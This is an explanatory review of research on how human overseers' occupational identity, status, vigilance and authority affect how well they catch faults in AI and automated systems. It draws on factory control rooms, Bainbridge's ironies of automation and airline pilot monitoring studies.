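# Occupational identity of human overseers and the quality of AI oversight

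## What overseers do and how occupational identity could affect it

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a statistics course at a German university through a semester. Their 159 students worked through exercises with an AI learning assistant. For three months, on top of their weekly tutorials and grading, the tutors opened at least five of the anonymised conversations each week, looked for bad behaviour by the assistant, and wrote down how it should have behaved.

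The tutors were doing human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines this as supervision of a system by one or more people, who usually have the authority to change what the system does or what follows from it. An overseer is assigned to monitor an automated system or its outputs and to intervene when something is wrong. Overseers often used to do the task by hand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes experts in many fields moving from doing the work to checking a machine's version of it. This move can change how they and others see their occupation, which may affect how well they check the machine's work.

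Some overseers watch in real time, as a safety driver does in a self-driving car. They can prevent harm, but only if they are paying attention in the few seconds that matter. The tutors reviewed afterwards, so they could choose when to review and what to sample, but any bad advice had already reached a student. In a third arrangement, the overseer must approve each output before it takes effect. This can become rubber-stamping, or approving outputs without forming one's own judgment, even though it looks like the strictest check. Faas and colleagues follow a taxonomy that treats the approver as part of the process that produces the output, although in ordinary speech that person is still an overseer. On this taxonomy, a gate that people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

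### Measuring oversight quality

Oversight quality covers how many real faults an overseer catches, how many false alarms they raise, and whether they act on what they find. Psychologists analyze the first two with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well someone can tell faulty outputs from sound ones and how readily they call an output faulty.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are faulty. A bold reviewer and a hesitant reviewer each check every output.

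| | Bold reviewer | Hesitant reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught, out of 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% |
| False alarms, out of 980 | 121 | 22 |
| False-alarm rate | 12.3% | 2.2% |
| Correct verdicts, out of 1,000 | 875 | 968 |

The two reviewers have the same skill, measured as sensitivity (d′). Sensitivity is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, after each rate is converted into its position on a standard bell curve. It is 0.84 − (−1.16) = 2.0 for the bold reviewer and 0 − (−2.0) = 2.0 for the hesitant reviewer. The reviewers differ in their response criterion, the amount of suspicion each needs before objecting.

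Whether an employer should prefer the bold or the hesitant reviewer depends on how much harm a missed fault does. The bold reviewer catches six more faults but raises 99 more false alarms, which is well worth it if the outputs are drug doses but perhaps a nuisance if they are product descriptions. The share of correct verdicts is a poor guide, since a reviewer who approved everything would be right 980 times, more often than either of them. The number of faults caught can mislead too. A reviewer who skims, with a d′ of only 1, would catch about nine faults at the bold reviewer's false-alarm rate. That is close to the hesitant reviewer's count, even though the skimmer needs to check outputs more carefully and the hesitant reviewer needs to flag suspected faults more readily.

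### Why watching is hard

Vigilance is sustained attention to rare or faint signs that action is needed. Its experimental study began in 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his experiment, in which people watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported its occasional double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, their accuracy dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly. A fall in detection or a rise in reaction time as a watch goes on is called the vigilance decrement. On demanding tasks it can begin within five minutes, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, a 2023 study of vigilance and heart activity. Mackworth improved performance with shorter spells, breaks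 and feedback.

Later researchers came to regard sitting and watching as hard work, although it looks like rest. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) reviews resource-depletion theories, which treat prolonged monitoring as stressful and demanding.

Researchers dispute how much motivation can affect this. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* (2022) points out that even highly motivated people struggled to keep their attention on Mackworth's clock without mistakes. But Hemmerich and colleagues report an argument that much of the decrement is a shift of criterion, meaning that people can still see the signal late in the watch but, for reasons of effort and motivation, have become less willing to report it. One study found that sensitivity fell as well, but subsequent studies with the same method found that only the stricter criterion and momentary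 lapses of attention were robust predictors of the decrement. If that holds up, an overseer's attitude to the job could affect performance by changing the criterion. However, volunteers watching a clock hand have no occupation at stake, and a person who has learned how rare the signals are has good reason to demand more evidence.

Automation complacency, meaning reduced checking of a system that is usually right, instead comes from the system's good record and can develop without a long period of monitoring. In the example above, a reviewer who spends one minute on each output encounters one fault every 50 minutes, on average. Sterz and colleagues observe that diverting attention from a reliable system is rational, and that if nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". A related problem is automation bias, in which people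 rely on the system's answer instead of looking for themselves.

### Occupational identity, status and threat

Nelson and Irwin (2014), in *Defining What We Do-All Over Again*, describe occupational identity as the overlap between "who we are" and "what we do". In practice, it is a worker's answer to what people in their line of work do and what makes them good at it. Nelson and Irwin used 199 articles from 22 years of library journals to study how American librarians answered this when internet search arrived. According to the University of Oregon's *Internet search engines drove U.S. librarians to redefine themselves* (2013), librarians first dismissed search engines as a niche. Then they accepted that the engines could handle simple questions but kept interpretation for themselves. Next they offered their expertise to the search companies, which proceeded without them. Finally, they worked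 on scholarly search tools and came to describe a librarian as someone who connects patrons with useful material, rather than as the person with the best answer.

Many of these librarians were building searchable databases themselves, so ignorance does not explain their early dismissal. Nelson and Irwin call this a paradox of expertise, in which deep knowledge of the older kind of searching led librarians to misjudge the new kind. An expert overseer could misjudge a machine in the same way. The study also shows that an occupation can redefine its identity and survive, so a threatened identity need not stay threatened. However, its evidence comes from journal articles that librarians wrote for one another, which cannot show whether reference librarians did their jobs better or worse.

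Petriglieri (2011), in *Under Threat*, defines identity threat as an experience that a person takes to indicate "potential harm to the value, meanings, or enactment of an identity". For a translator who now corrects machine drafts, the change could harm the identity's value if clients stop admiring the work, its meaning if "translator" comes to stand for someone who tidies up after software, and its enactment if the translator no longer translates. Whether the change is a threat depends on how the person interprets it, so a colleague who always found first drafts tedious may feel relief instead.

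Occupational status is the esteem that an occupation's members, colleagues in other jobs and the public have for it. Status loss is a fall in the esteem, rank or recognition that a person or occupation used to have. It often accompanies a threat to occupational identity, because a threat to an identity's value calls its "esteem, status, or worth" into question, in the wording that *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* (2026) quotes. Either can also occur without the other, as when a surgeon whom everyone still reveres misses operating, or a clerk who never cared about being a clerk loses rank.

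### Four routes from identity to oversight

Occupational identity could most obviously affect oversight through effort. An overseer who has come to think the job worthless may open fewer files and read them faster, which would lower sensitivity. Some research on AI at work is consistent with this. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk* connects the fear of replacement with withdrawal behaviour, and *A Moderated Mediation Model of AI-Driven Identity Threats and Employee Cyberloafing* (2026) presents a model in which loss of skill leads to identity threat, which in turn leads to private internet use in working hours. Withdrawal and cyberloafing are plausibly related to careless checking, but neither measures how many faults an overseer misses. Identity threat could also increase effort. *Under threat* (2021), which shares its main title with Petriglieri's article, argues that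 a threat to occupational identity produces negative emotion and also makes people seek more feedback, so a worried overseer may check more carefully.

Identity could also shift an overseer's criterion without changing their skill. Someone who still feels like an expert will query a doubtful output, while someone who feels like the machine's attendant may let it pass. Pride can also lead to needless overrides. Sterz and colleagues mention people in badly designed jobs who override outputs to feel "needed", and an overseer like that would have more hits but also more false alarms.

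Occupational identity could also affect who takes the job and who keeps it. The Rotterdam School of Management lists burnout, reduced performance and turnover among the possible results of identity threat, but it draws on research about pregnant leaders and LGBTQ+ professionals, whose situation is quite different from that of a demoted expert. If overseers react similarly, those with the best alternatives will probably leave first, and average oversight quality will drop even if no individual becomes less careful. Recruitment could also suffer where the job counts as "dirty work", the sociological term for necessary work that others regard as physically, socially or morally tainted.

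Of the ways occupational identity could affect oversight, the effect through skill is the slowest. Deskilling is the loss of ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over a task, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in industrial plants in 1983. Overseers who still think of the old craft as "what I do" have more reason to keep practising it than those who have accepted the title of monitor. Loss of skill may also affect identity, since the cyberloafing model treats it as a source of identity threat. A study lasting one afternoon would not detect either effect.

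### Rival explanations

Each of these effects could have a more ordinary cause than occupational identity. Limits of attention would make even a radar operator who is proud of the job miss signals by the second half-hour. A heavy workload can also make overseers miss errors. When Faas and colleagues asked experts to check an AI's grading of student answers, they gave them 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every one and found the approach ineffective and frustrating. Time pressure is enough to explain a fault missed at that pace. Low pay could drive out skilled people and discourage the rest from careful work, whatever they think of their occupation.

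The effects of lacking authority are harder to separate from those of identity. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. So an overseer may sound detached from the work because they lack real power rather than because they have lost prestige. Sterz and colleagues suggest that even people with the formal power to override may hold back if they must file a report each time and expect to have trouble explaining themselves.

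A clean test would vary only how overseers regard their work and keep their screen, pace, pay and authority the same. Such tests are rarely possible in workplaces, because employers who automate a task tend to change all of these at once. Studies of role redesign, a deliberate change in a job's tasks, discretion, feedback, contacts or title, have the same problem. If detection improves after a redesign that gives overseers both more respect and more time, either could be the reason. Because pay and authority are part of what gives an occupation its status, even a very careful study could not fully separate their effects from those of occupational identity.

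### Fitting intentions and the law

Sterz and colleagues offer a way to sort these causes. In their account, an overseer must meet four conditions to be effective, and meeting all four is enough: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation to see a risk and what would avert it. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out. Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, above all the intention to reduce risk. The first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. An overseer without authority lacks causal power. Lost skill and excessive pace damage epistemic access, and a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander takes away self-control.

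Occupational identity is most directly relevant to the condition of fitting intentions. An overseer who can stop the system, knows enough and is clear-headed, but cannot be bothered to act, is ineffective on this account. So is one with a conflicting interest, such as a personnel manager who must pick the best candidates and also guard against unfair rejections. The line between fitting intentions and self-control is blurred, and the paper acknowledges that learned carelessness could fall on either side. The paper also lists what helps and hinders each condition, with motivation and job design among the helps, but it offers this list as a reasoned proposal for others to test.

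European law covers the first three conditions far better than the fourth. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs, override them and stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the start at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that clear standards for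 "effective" oversight are still hard to define. The Act hardly addresses motivation. Sterz and colleagues examined the version that the European Parliament approved in 2024 and found "little direct equivalent" of fitting intentions, apart from the duty concerning automation bias and the pressure of fines. An employer could meet Article 26's requirements for competence, training, authority and support with overseers who do not care whether they find anything.

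## Plant operators moved from the shop floor to the control room

In the 1970s and 1980s, pulp and paper companies moved many operators from the machinery into control rooms, where computers ran the process and operators followed it on screens. Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, studied several of these mills, along with offices and other workplaces, for her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). For *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, Burton-Jones and a team of readers spent six months reducing Zuboff's book to linked claims, each backed by quotations.

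### From touch and smell to numbers

Papermakers used to run their machines largely by their senses. They listened to the equipment, watched the tension of the moving sheet and touched the paper to judge how damp it was. Operators in the pulp mill could tell by feel and smell whether a batch was right. Zuboff called this action-centered skill. Workers learned it by doing the job, used it on the spot and often could not put it into words.

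In the control room, operators worked from numbers instead. If a moisture reading rose, an operator had to work out whether the paper was really wetter, the sensor was faulty or something had changed earlier in the process. Zuboff called this ability intellective skill and described it as a combination of abstraction, explicit inference and procedural reasoning. Even someone who had excelled on the shop floor could be poor at the new job.

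In the passages that Burton-Jones collects, many operators felt after the move that they could no longer see or touch their work, and they described losing control and feeling vulnerable. They also distrusted the data. Some distrust is useful in an overseer, since a person who doubts a sensor may go and look at the vat. But an operator who distrusts every reading equally cannot tell a fault from normal running, and so has low sensitivity however suspicious they are. For many operators these reactions passed, and once they had learned what the numbers stood for, they began to use them to find trends and causes that nobody could have felt by hand.

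### Operators and managers

The computers also gave operators information that only managers used to have. Zuboff (1996), in *The Emperor's New Information Economy*, uses the word "informate" for this effect. A computer that automates a task also records it, and anyone with access and the right skills can read the record. Much of managers' authority had come from having this information, so a well-informed operator could threaten their position.

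At one mill, a new system showed operators the costs of the process as they ran it, and they used it to make profitable adjustments. Managers then took over some of this work. One operator said managers had a "bigger job security problem" because the operators had a union and the managers did not. A manager admitted fearing that the organisation would fall apart if managers stopped controlling things. So the system threatened the occupational identity of managers as well as operators, and the managers' reaction limited what the operators could do as overseers.

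Zuboff thought managers and operators could get caught in a vicious circle, in which managers gave operators little discretion because they doubted that operators were smart enough, and operators withdrew because they had little discretion. At one plant, operators argued that their wages should have risen with their responsibility. Some stopped doing tasks that were formally part of their jobs. Others decided that seeing a reading did not oblige them to respond to it. Elsewhere in the book, Zuboff attributes disappointing performance to "sins of omission", meaning that operators refused to notice, think about or explore what was on their screens.

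This is the closest the book comes to linking resentment with poor oversight, and the link is plausible. However, Zuboff did not count the faults that these operators missed, and their resentment coincided with a pay dispute, limited authority and unfamiliar equipment. An observer would have struggled to tell whether an operator was unwilling or unable to read the data. Later researchers did little to settle the question. Burton-Jones examined 186 articles in leading information systems journals that cited the book, found that only 33 engaged with its ideas in detail, and noted that nobody had yet tested its theory.

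Zuboff predicted in 1996 that the managerial hierarchy in its familiar form would be gone in about 25 years, which has not happened. A senior employee at a pulp and paper mill expected that the mill of the future would need one engineer and a dog, and that the dog would bite the engineer if he tried to alter the automated process. *One Engineer and a Dog* (Sinclair, Bailey and Dubois, 2003), a study of the industry in Alabama, takes its title from this remark.

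### The case that automation restored dignity

The sociologist Robert Blauner had reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Alienation and Freedom* (1964). He used survey answers and interviews to compare American workers in printing, textiles, car assembly and chemicals. He defined alienation as powerlessness, meaningless work, isolation from other people and a lack of personal involvement. He found little of it among printers, who still practised a craft, more among textile workers who minded machines, and the most among workers on the car assembly line. But alienation fell again in chemical plants, where materials flow continuously through pipes and operators watch instruments.

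Blauner's explanation was that chemical operators had regained control over their working day. They set their own pace, moved around the plant, worked in teams and were responsible for expensive equipment. This responsibility replaced manual skill as a source of dignity. If Blauner was right, a worker can gain status by becoming an overseer.

Blauner and Zuboff disagree less than they appear to, because their accounts use different comparisons. Blauner compared chemical operators with assembly-line workers, while Zuboff's papermakers compared the control room with their own earlier work, at which they had been expert. A former assembly-line worker and a former papermaker could reasonably have opposite feelings about the same job.

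The sociologist Duncan Gallie's *In Search of the New Working Class* (1978) compared four BP oil refineries, two in France and two in Britain, to test the optimistic view that continuous-process work reconciles workers to their employers. The refineries used similar technology, so the work should have had this effect in both countries, but the French workers were much more hostile to management than the British. Gallie attributed the difference to how managers exercised authority and to the unions' strategies. Two countries are a small sample, but the result is hard to explain if a control room by itself determines how operators regard their work.

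Later evidence also suggests that the effect depends on the job and the workplace. In the factories that the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) visited for a 1984 report, automation made maintenance more challenging, but numerically controlled machine tools were less challenging to operate than conventional ones. *Integrated manufacturing, empowerment, and company performance* (Patterson, West and Wall, 2004) found that, among 80 manufacturers, those that made more use of modern production methods tended to have more enriched jobs. New machines could also create a status divide. *Shopfloor attitudes towards advanced manufacturing technology* (1992) describes a machining workshop where the usual conflict between managers and operators soon gave way to bad feeling between workers who used the new machines and those who did not.

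Blauner and Gallie studied workers' attitudes and relations with employers. Neither measured how well operators noticed faults, and operators who are content in their jobs can still miss them.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gives reasons to expect monitoring to go wrong even when operators are content. She argues that plant designers who consider operators unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them whatever tasks nobody knows how to automate. In practice, these tasks are to watch the automatic system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a commentary on her work, objects to the designers' view of operators, arguing that variation in how people work is an asset and that few of the usual safety measures would succeed without it.

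Mackworth's clock experiment showed that people are bad at monitoring, so Bainbridge argues that alarms must do it for them. But then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working, and complacency makes that unlikely once the equipment has run well for a long time. Some employers make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so that no trend is visible until the process is out of control.

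Even an alert operator may be unable to tell whether the computer is right. Companies install it because it can make decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the operator cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether it seems acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that this task is impossible, because if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how it can be good enough to assess them.

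Physical skills also fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner when taking over. Experienced operators move a process to a new level with few adjustments, so the output changes smoothly, while beginners overshoot and correct themselves, which makes the output swing back and forth. When the output swings, the out-of-practice expert will also struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, and the job then calls for more skill than usual.

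Knowledge also fades without use, since people recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Manual operators kept a mental picture of the plant's current state, and some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to build it up. Someone who only monitors the plant and suddenly has to act has no such picture and must decide with very little information. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

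Her first remedy for lost skill is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that is impractical, they should practise on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. She advises against staging computer failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. The most reliable plants may need to spend the most on training, since their operators get the least practice on the job.

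Bainbridge based this argument on other people's experiments and did not follow a group of operators through automation. Researchers have since measured deskilling directly in medicine, and a separate body of research covers airline pilots' attention. If she is right, even a proud and diligent operator will become worse at taking over, so a study of identity cannot treat a decline in performance after automation as, by itself, a sign of low morale.

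### Skill, status and pay

Bainbridge also mentions one automated plant she knew of where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She takes this as a sign of how important skill is to people, though boredom could also explain it. She recommends a period of manual control in each shift to preserve skill, so the night operators may have been giving themselves practice that the plant's designers had not provided, against their managers' wishes.

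Skilled operators know that they can take over if they have to. Bainbridge considers monitoring one of the worst types of job for operators without that assurance, because it is very boring and carries great responsibility but offers no chance to acquire the abilities that the responsibility requires. Skill is also a major part of a worker's status, both at work and outside it, so operators find it hard to accept a job that consists only of monitoring. They may insist on high pay as "the remaining symbol of a status" that the work no longer justifies.

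Zuboff's operators also wanted more money, but they argued that their responsibility had increased. Both accounts could be true of the same control room if the work needs less manual skill than before but mistakes have worse consequences. An employer who considers only Bainbridge's account might dismiss a pay claim as nostalgia when the job has become more demanding.

High pay does not make up for a lack of control. Kalleberg (1987) describes a Swedish study of well-paid, healthy workers who made skilled judgements in under ten seconds each, at a pace set by machines. Over five to seven years they developed serious stress reactions and other illnesses. After comparing them with two groups of similar age, the researchers concluded that the most important cause was probably lack of control over the pace, the methods and their own movements. Neither deskilling nor low pay is a convincing explanation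 for these workers' illnesses.

Similarly, Bainbridge reports a preliminary study in which operators felt a greater sense of achievement when they had a highly controllable process, a well-designed interface and varied activities. Operators with good control of the process, whether by hand or through adequate automatic equipment, were also less stressed. This suggests that automation need not make the job worse, although the study found only correlations. Bainbridge notes that high stress leads to errors, and that poor health and low job satisfaction lead to absence, but she has no data on whether a loss of status makes operators miss more faults.

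### Giving operators authority to fix faults

If lack of control is the problem, giving operators more of it should help. In *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990) tested this in a factory with computer-controlled assembly machines. They followed the change from specialist control to operator control over time. Under specialist control, the more common arrangement, operators ran and monitored the machines and left problems to engineers or other specialists. Under operator control, they dealt with most problems themselves, and they received training in basic maintenance and in correcting faults.

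Machine downtime fell after the change, especially in "high-variance" systems, where operating problems are frequent and hard to predict. Operators also reported more satisfaction with the work itself. They felt less pressure even though they now had more responsibility, which fits Bainbridge's view that responsibility is hardest to bear when a worker lacks the means to handle it.

The study is useful here because it measures machine performance as well as morale, but downtime is an imperfect measure of oversight quality. It includes stoppages that operators could not have prevented and leaves out defective products that go unnoticed while the machine runs. It also rises when an operator stops a machine because of a false alarm, and may stay low for a while when an operator ignores a real warning. The results therefore cannot show whether operators became better at distinguishing faults from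 normal running.

The researchers also did not isolate the effect of status, since the operators gained authority, training and more interesting work at the same time. In *Advanced manufacturing technology and work design*, Wall, Corbett and colleagues set out a framework for studying such jobs. Its four main elements are control, cognitive demand, responsibility for production and social interaction, and do not include how highly other people regard the operator.

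### Motivation, learning or faster response

Downtime could have fallen because operators fixed faults without waiting for an engineer, because they learned to prevent faults, or because they cared more. The records of stoppages help to distinguish faster repair from prevention. Suppose a machine stops ten times a week for 12 minutes each time, including eight minutes waiting for an engineer, so weekly downtime is 120 minutes. If operators fix the same faults without waiting, there will still be ten stoppages, but each will last four minutes and downtime will fall to 40 minutes. If they instead learn to prevent half the faults, there will be five stoppages of 12 minutes, and downtime will fall to 60 minutes.

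The Sheffield researchers later reanalysed the factory data to make this comparison. The improvement came mainly from fewer stoppages, which suggests that operators were preventing faults. Operators can learn what tends to precede faults if they handle them themselves, rather than handing every one to an engineer and never finding out what was wrong. This is also what one would expect from Bainbridge's argument that people learn about a process by acting on it and seeing what follows.

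Motivation could also explain the fall in stoppages, because a more motivated operator might prevent faults by watching more closely. It could explain the larger effect on high-variance systems too, since even a highly motivated operator can do little to reduce downtime on a machine that seldom stops.

*Realizing the potential of empowerment* (2001) provides better evidence against motivation as the main cause. It studied a British workplace where operators of complex machinery had already received more responsibility for managing faults, but performance had not improved as expected. The researchers suspected that operators were not getting enough information about their results, so they gave them specific and timely feedback on faults that operators could correct themselves. Operators then relied less on engineers, and the machines spent more of their time in use. The number of calls to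 engineers continued to fall, as one would expect if the operators were learning.

Operators reported no change in their motivation over this period, but they did report sharing more knowledge and being less likely to make expensive mistakes. Their motivation may already have risen when they received their new responsibilities, and people do not always judge their own motivation well. Even so, responsibility without feedback had not produced the expected gains, and performance improved once operators received feedback. An employer who gives overseers a better title and more responsibility, but never tells them which faults they missed, could be similarly disappointed.

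Research on other kinds of work has found similar results. In a volume edited by Cooper and Robertson (2004), *International Review of Industrial and Organizational Psychology*, Wall, Wood and Leach review a study of 337 employees at a service company. It measured whether employees found their work meaningful, felt competent, felt free to decide how to do their work and believed that it had an impact. Each of these was associated with higher performance ratings from supervisors, but when the researchers took all four into account, only the feeling of competence still predicted the ratings. Feeling competent is part of occupational identity but also reflects actual skill, so identity may still affect performance. The result gives less support to the idea that overseers will perform better simply because they find the job meaningful.

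## Airline pilots who monitor the autopilot

Airline pilots have long training, legal authority over the aircraft and a strong professional identity. They also have a personal interest in catching faults, because they are on board. If status protects overseers against lapses of attention, pilots should be among the best protected.

### What the automation leaves for pilots

Before departure, pilots enter the route into a flight management computer as a series of waypoints, some with a required altitude or speed. Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, explain how the computer then does planning that pilots would otherwise do themselves. Suppose an airliner at 39,000 feet must cross a waypoint at 16,000 feet. Descending 23,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute takes 11.5 minutes. At 5.5 nautical miles a minute, the airliner covers about 63 miles in that time, so the computer starts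 the descent that far before the waypoint. Pilots can also choose a simpler mode, in which they estimate the starting point and set each new altitude and speed by hand.

Pilots have less to do during cruise. They change radio frequency as they pass from one controller's sector to the next, read messages from the airline, prepare for the arrival and check that the automation is doing what they intended. The "pilot flying" is responsible for the flight path even when the autopilot is on. The "pilot monitoring" watches the aircraft and the other pilot, and helps with the radio and checklists.

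Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, trace this division of work to the 1972 crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401. The crew were so occupied with a landing-gear light whose bulb had burned out that they did not notice the aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines then made monitoring one pilot's main job and required that pilot to call out altitudes during climbs and descents. Unlike Zuboff's papermakers, who gave up their old work when they moved to the control room, airline pilots commonly alternate between flying and monitoring from one flight to the next.

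### What pilots think about while the automation flies

For the 2014 study, Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and Schooler, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, put 18 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. Each took the role of pilot flying for an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the task at hand, another part of the flight, such as what to expect later, or something unrelated, such as dinner. Each pilot answered eight times.

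| Situation when asked | Task at hand | Other thoughts about the flight | Unrelated thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less automation | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| More automation | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing a required altitude or speed | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting the requirement | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Operating the automation's controls | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Not operating them | 24% | 52% | 25% |

Pilots thought ahead more when they used more automation, as its designers had hoped, but they did not have more unrelated thoughts. Unrelated thoughts were most common when the flight was going well and the pilots' hands were free. The comparison between levels of automation is weak, because pilots chose the level themselves and only 24 of the 144 answers came at the lower one. The pilots also knew that someone was evaluating them, and the flight was short and busy, so their minds probably wander more on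 long flights. *Thoughts in Flight* concludes that removing the remaining bugs from cockpit automation might simply give pilots more time to think about something else.

### A quarter of altitude calls missed

The 2015 study tested whether pilots also missed things. Its 16 Boeing 747 pilots had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. Each served as pilot monitoring and had to make nine altitude calls over three simulated flight segments of about 16 minutes each. Two calls went unrecorded because of experimenter error. Of the other 142, the pilots missed 35, or 25%, and only one pilot made all nine.

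Pilots made only 42% of the calls that came due while they were talking or operating equipment, compared with 82% of the others. Much of this activity was part of the job, such as answering air traffic control, so a conscientious pilot can miss an altitude call by replying promptly to a controller. The vigilance decrement does not explain these misses. Performance did not fall significantly between the first call in a segment and the third, probably because other duties kept interrupting the watch.

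Mind wandering also played a part. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts in 36% of their answers, and did so from the start of each segment. Experienced pilots already know how rarely the task needs their attention, which laboratory volunteers have to learn. The researchers avoided questioning pilots when a call was due, since this might have reminded them to make it. A pilot's thoughts during a miss therefore have to be inferred from answers up to two minutes away. The researchers also recorded only whether a thought concerned the flight, not its subject.

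During arrivals, when one assigned altitude follows another without a break, pilots who next reported an unrelated thought had made 68% of their calls, compared with 91% for those who next reported thinking about the flight. During the final approach phase, the pattern reversed: pilots who next reported an unrelated thought had made 92% of their calls, compared with 70% for those who next reported thinking about the flight. Pilots in this phase often had to wait for a controller's next instruction, and 32 of their 38 unrelated thoughts came during these waits. So they seem to have had some control over when their minds wandered, which one would not expect if they had stopped caring about the job.

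Casner and Schooler linked nine misses to other duties, eight to unrelated thoughts and six to both, and could not explain the remaining 12. They argue that monitoring is close to a no-win task because people who stare continuously tire, people who do other things get distracted, and people who take mental breaks miss what happens during them. Their experiment supports the second and third points, but the first rests on laboratory research, since none of these pilots watched continuously for long. UC Santa Barbara's announcement, *Mission Impossible?*, suggests that humans are unlikely to improve however carefully employers select or train them. Casner and Schooler are less pessimistic in the paper and ask whether people could learn to confine mind wandering to safer moments.

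An altitude call is also a scheduled announcement, not a fault, so a pilot who forgets to make it might still notice an aircraft that fails to level off. The study did not measure false alarms, so its data cannot be used to calculate the pilots' sensitivity as signal detection theory defines it.

The study's most useful result on identity comes from comparing the same pilots as pilot flying and as pilot monitoring. At the highest level of automation, both pilots were in effect watching the automation, and they spent similar amounts of time on other tasks. Yet they reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time as pilot flying and 41% of the time as pilot monitoring. Their occupation, rank and experience were the same in both roles. Casner and Schooler suggest that the monitoring role may make pilots feel less involved in the flight. Another possible explanation is that pilots reasonably relax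 a little when a colleague is responsible for the flight path. In either case, an employer could lose much of an overseer's attention by making them the backup, even if their professional identity stayed intact.

### Northwest Airlines Flight 188

On 21 October 2009, an Airbus A320 carrying 144 passengers from San Diego to Minneapolis flew past its destination at 37,000 feet. It had been out of radio contact for about 77 minutes. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* traces the episode to an unfinished frequency change. The first officer acknowledged a controller's instruction to switch but probably dialled the new frequency without pressing the button to activate it. The captain was probably in the lavatory at the time, so no second pilot was there to notice.

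After the captain returned, the two began discussing a new scheduling system, which the airline had introduced as part of its merger with Delta. The captain's schedule for November required more commuting. Both pilots opened their laptops, against airline policy, and the first officer explained how the system worked. The captain later estimated that the conversation took about 15 minutes. Meanwhile, they missed eight text messages from the airline's dispatchers and at least nine automatic messages about the aircraft's position. They realised something was wrong only when a flight attendant called to ask when they would arrive. They turned around and landed safely.

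The captain had 18,641 flying hours and the first officer 13,811, and both had passed through proficiency checks within the previous 11 months. Both said they were rested, and their drug and alcohol tests were negative. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilots' failure to monitor the radio, instruments and progress of the flight after they became distracted. It did not blame low morale, although their conversation was about working conditions after a merger, and a conversation about another subject could have been just as absorbing. The cockpit's design also contributed, because the dispatchers' messages produced a light but no sound.

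Air traffic controllers were also overseers here, and they too were slow to react, taking almost 30 minutes to identify the aircraft as out of contact. Under their handbook, they were supposed to consider treating a flight as suspicious after five minutes of silence, but controllers said they lost contact with aircraft as often as several times a shift and usually regained it quickly. The NTSB thought this had probably made them complacent.

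### Renaming the "pilot not flying"

By the time of Flight 188, the industry had tried to raise the status of monitoring. *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, 2002) described monitoring as potentially the last line of defence against an accident. Sumwalt chaired the human factors and training group of the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, so some of the pressure for change came from within the occupation.

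The following year, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced "pilot not flying" with "pilot monitoring" in its guidance to airlines, *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2003). The FAA reasoned that it is better to describe pilots by what they are doing than by what they are not doing. Several airlines had already made the change. The FAA noted that manuals often specified the non-flying pilot's other duties, such as paperwork and passenger announcements, but seldom the duty to monitor.

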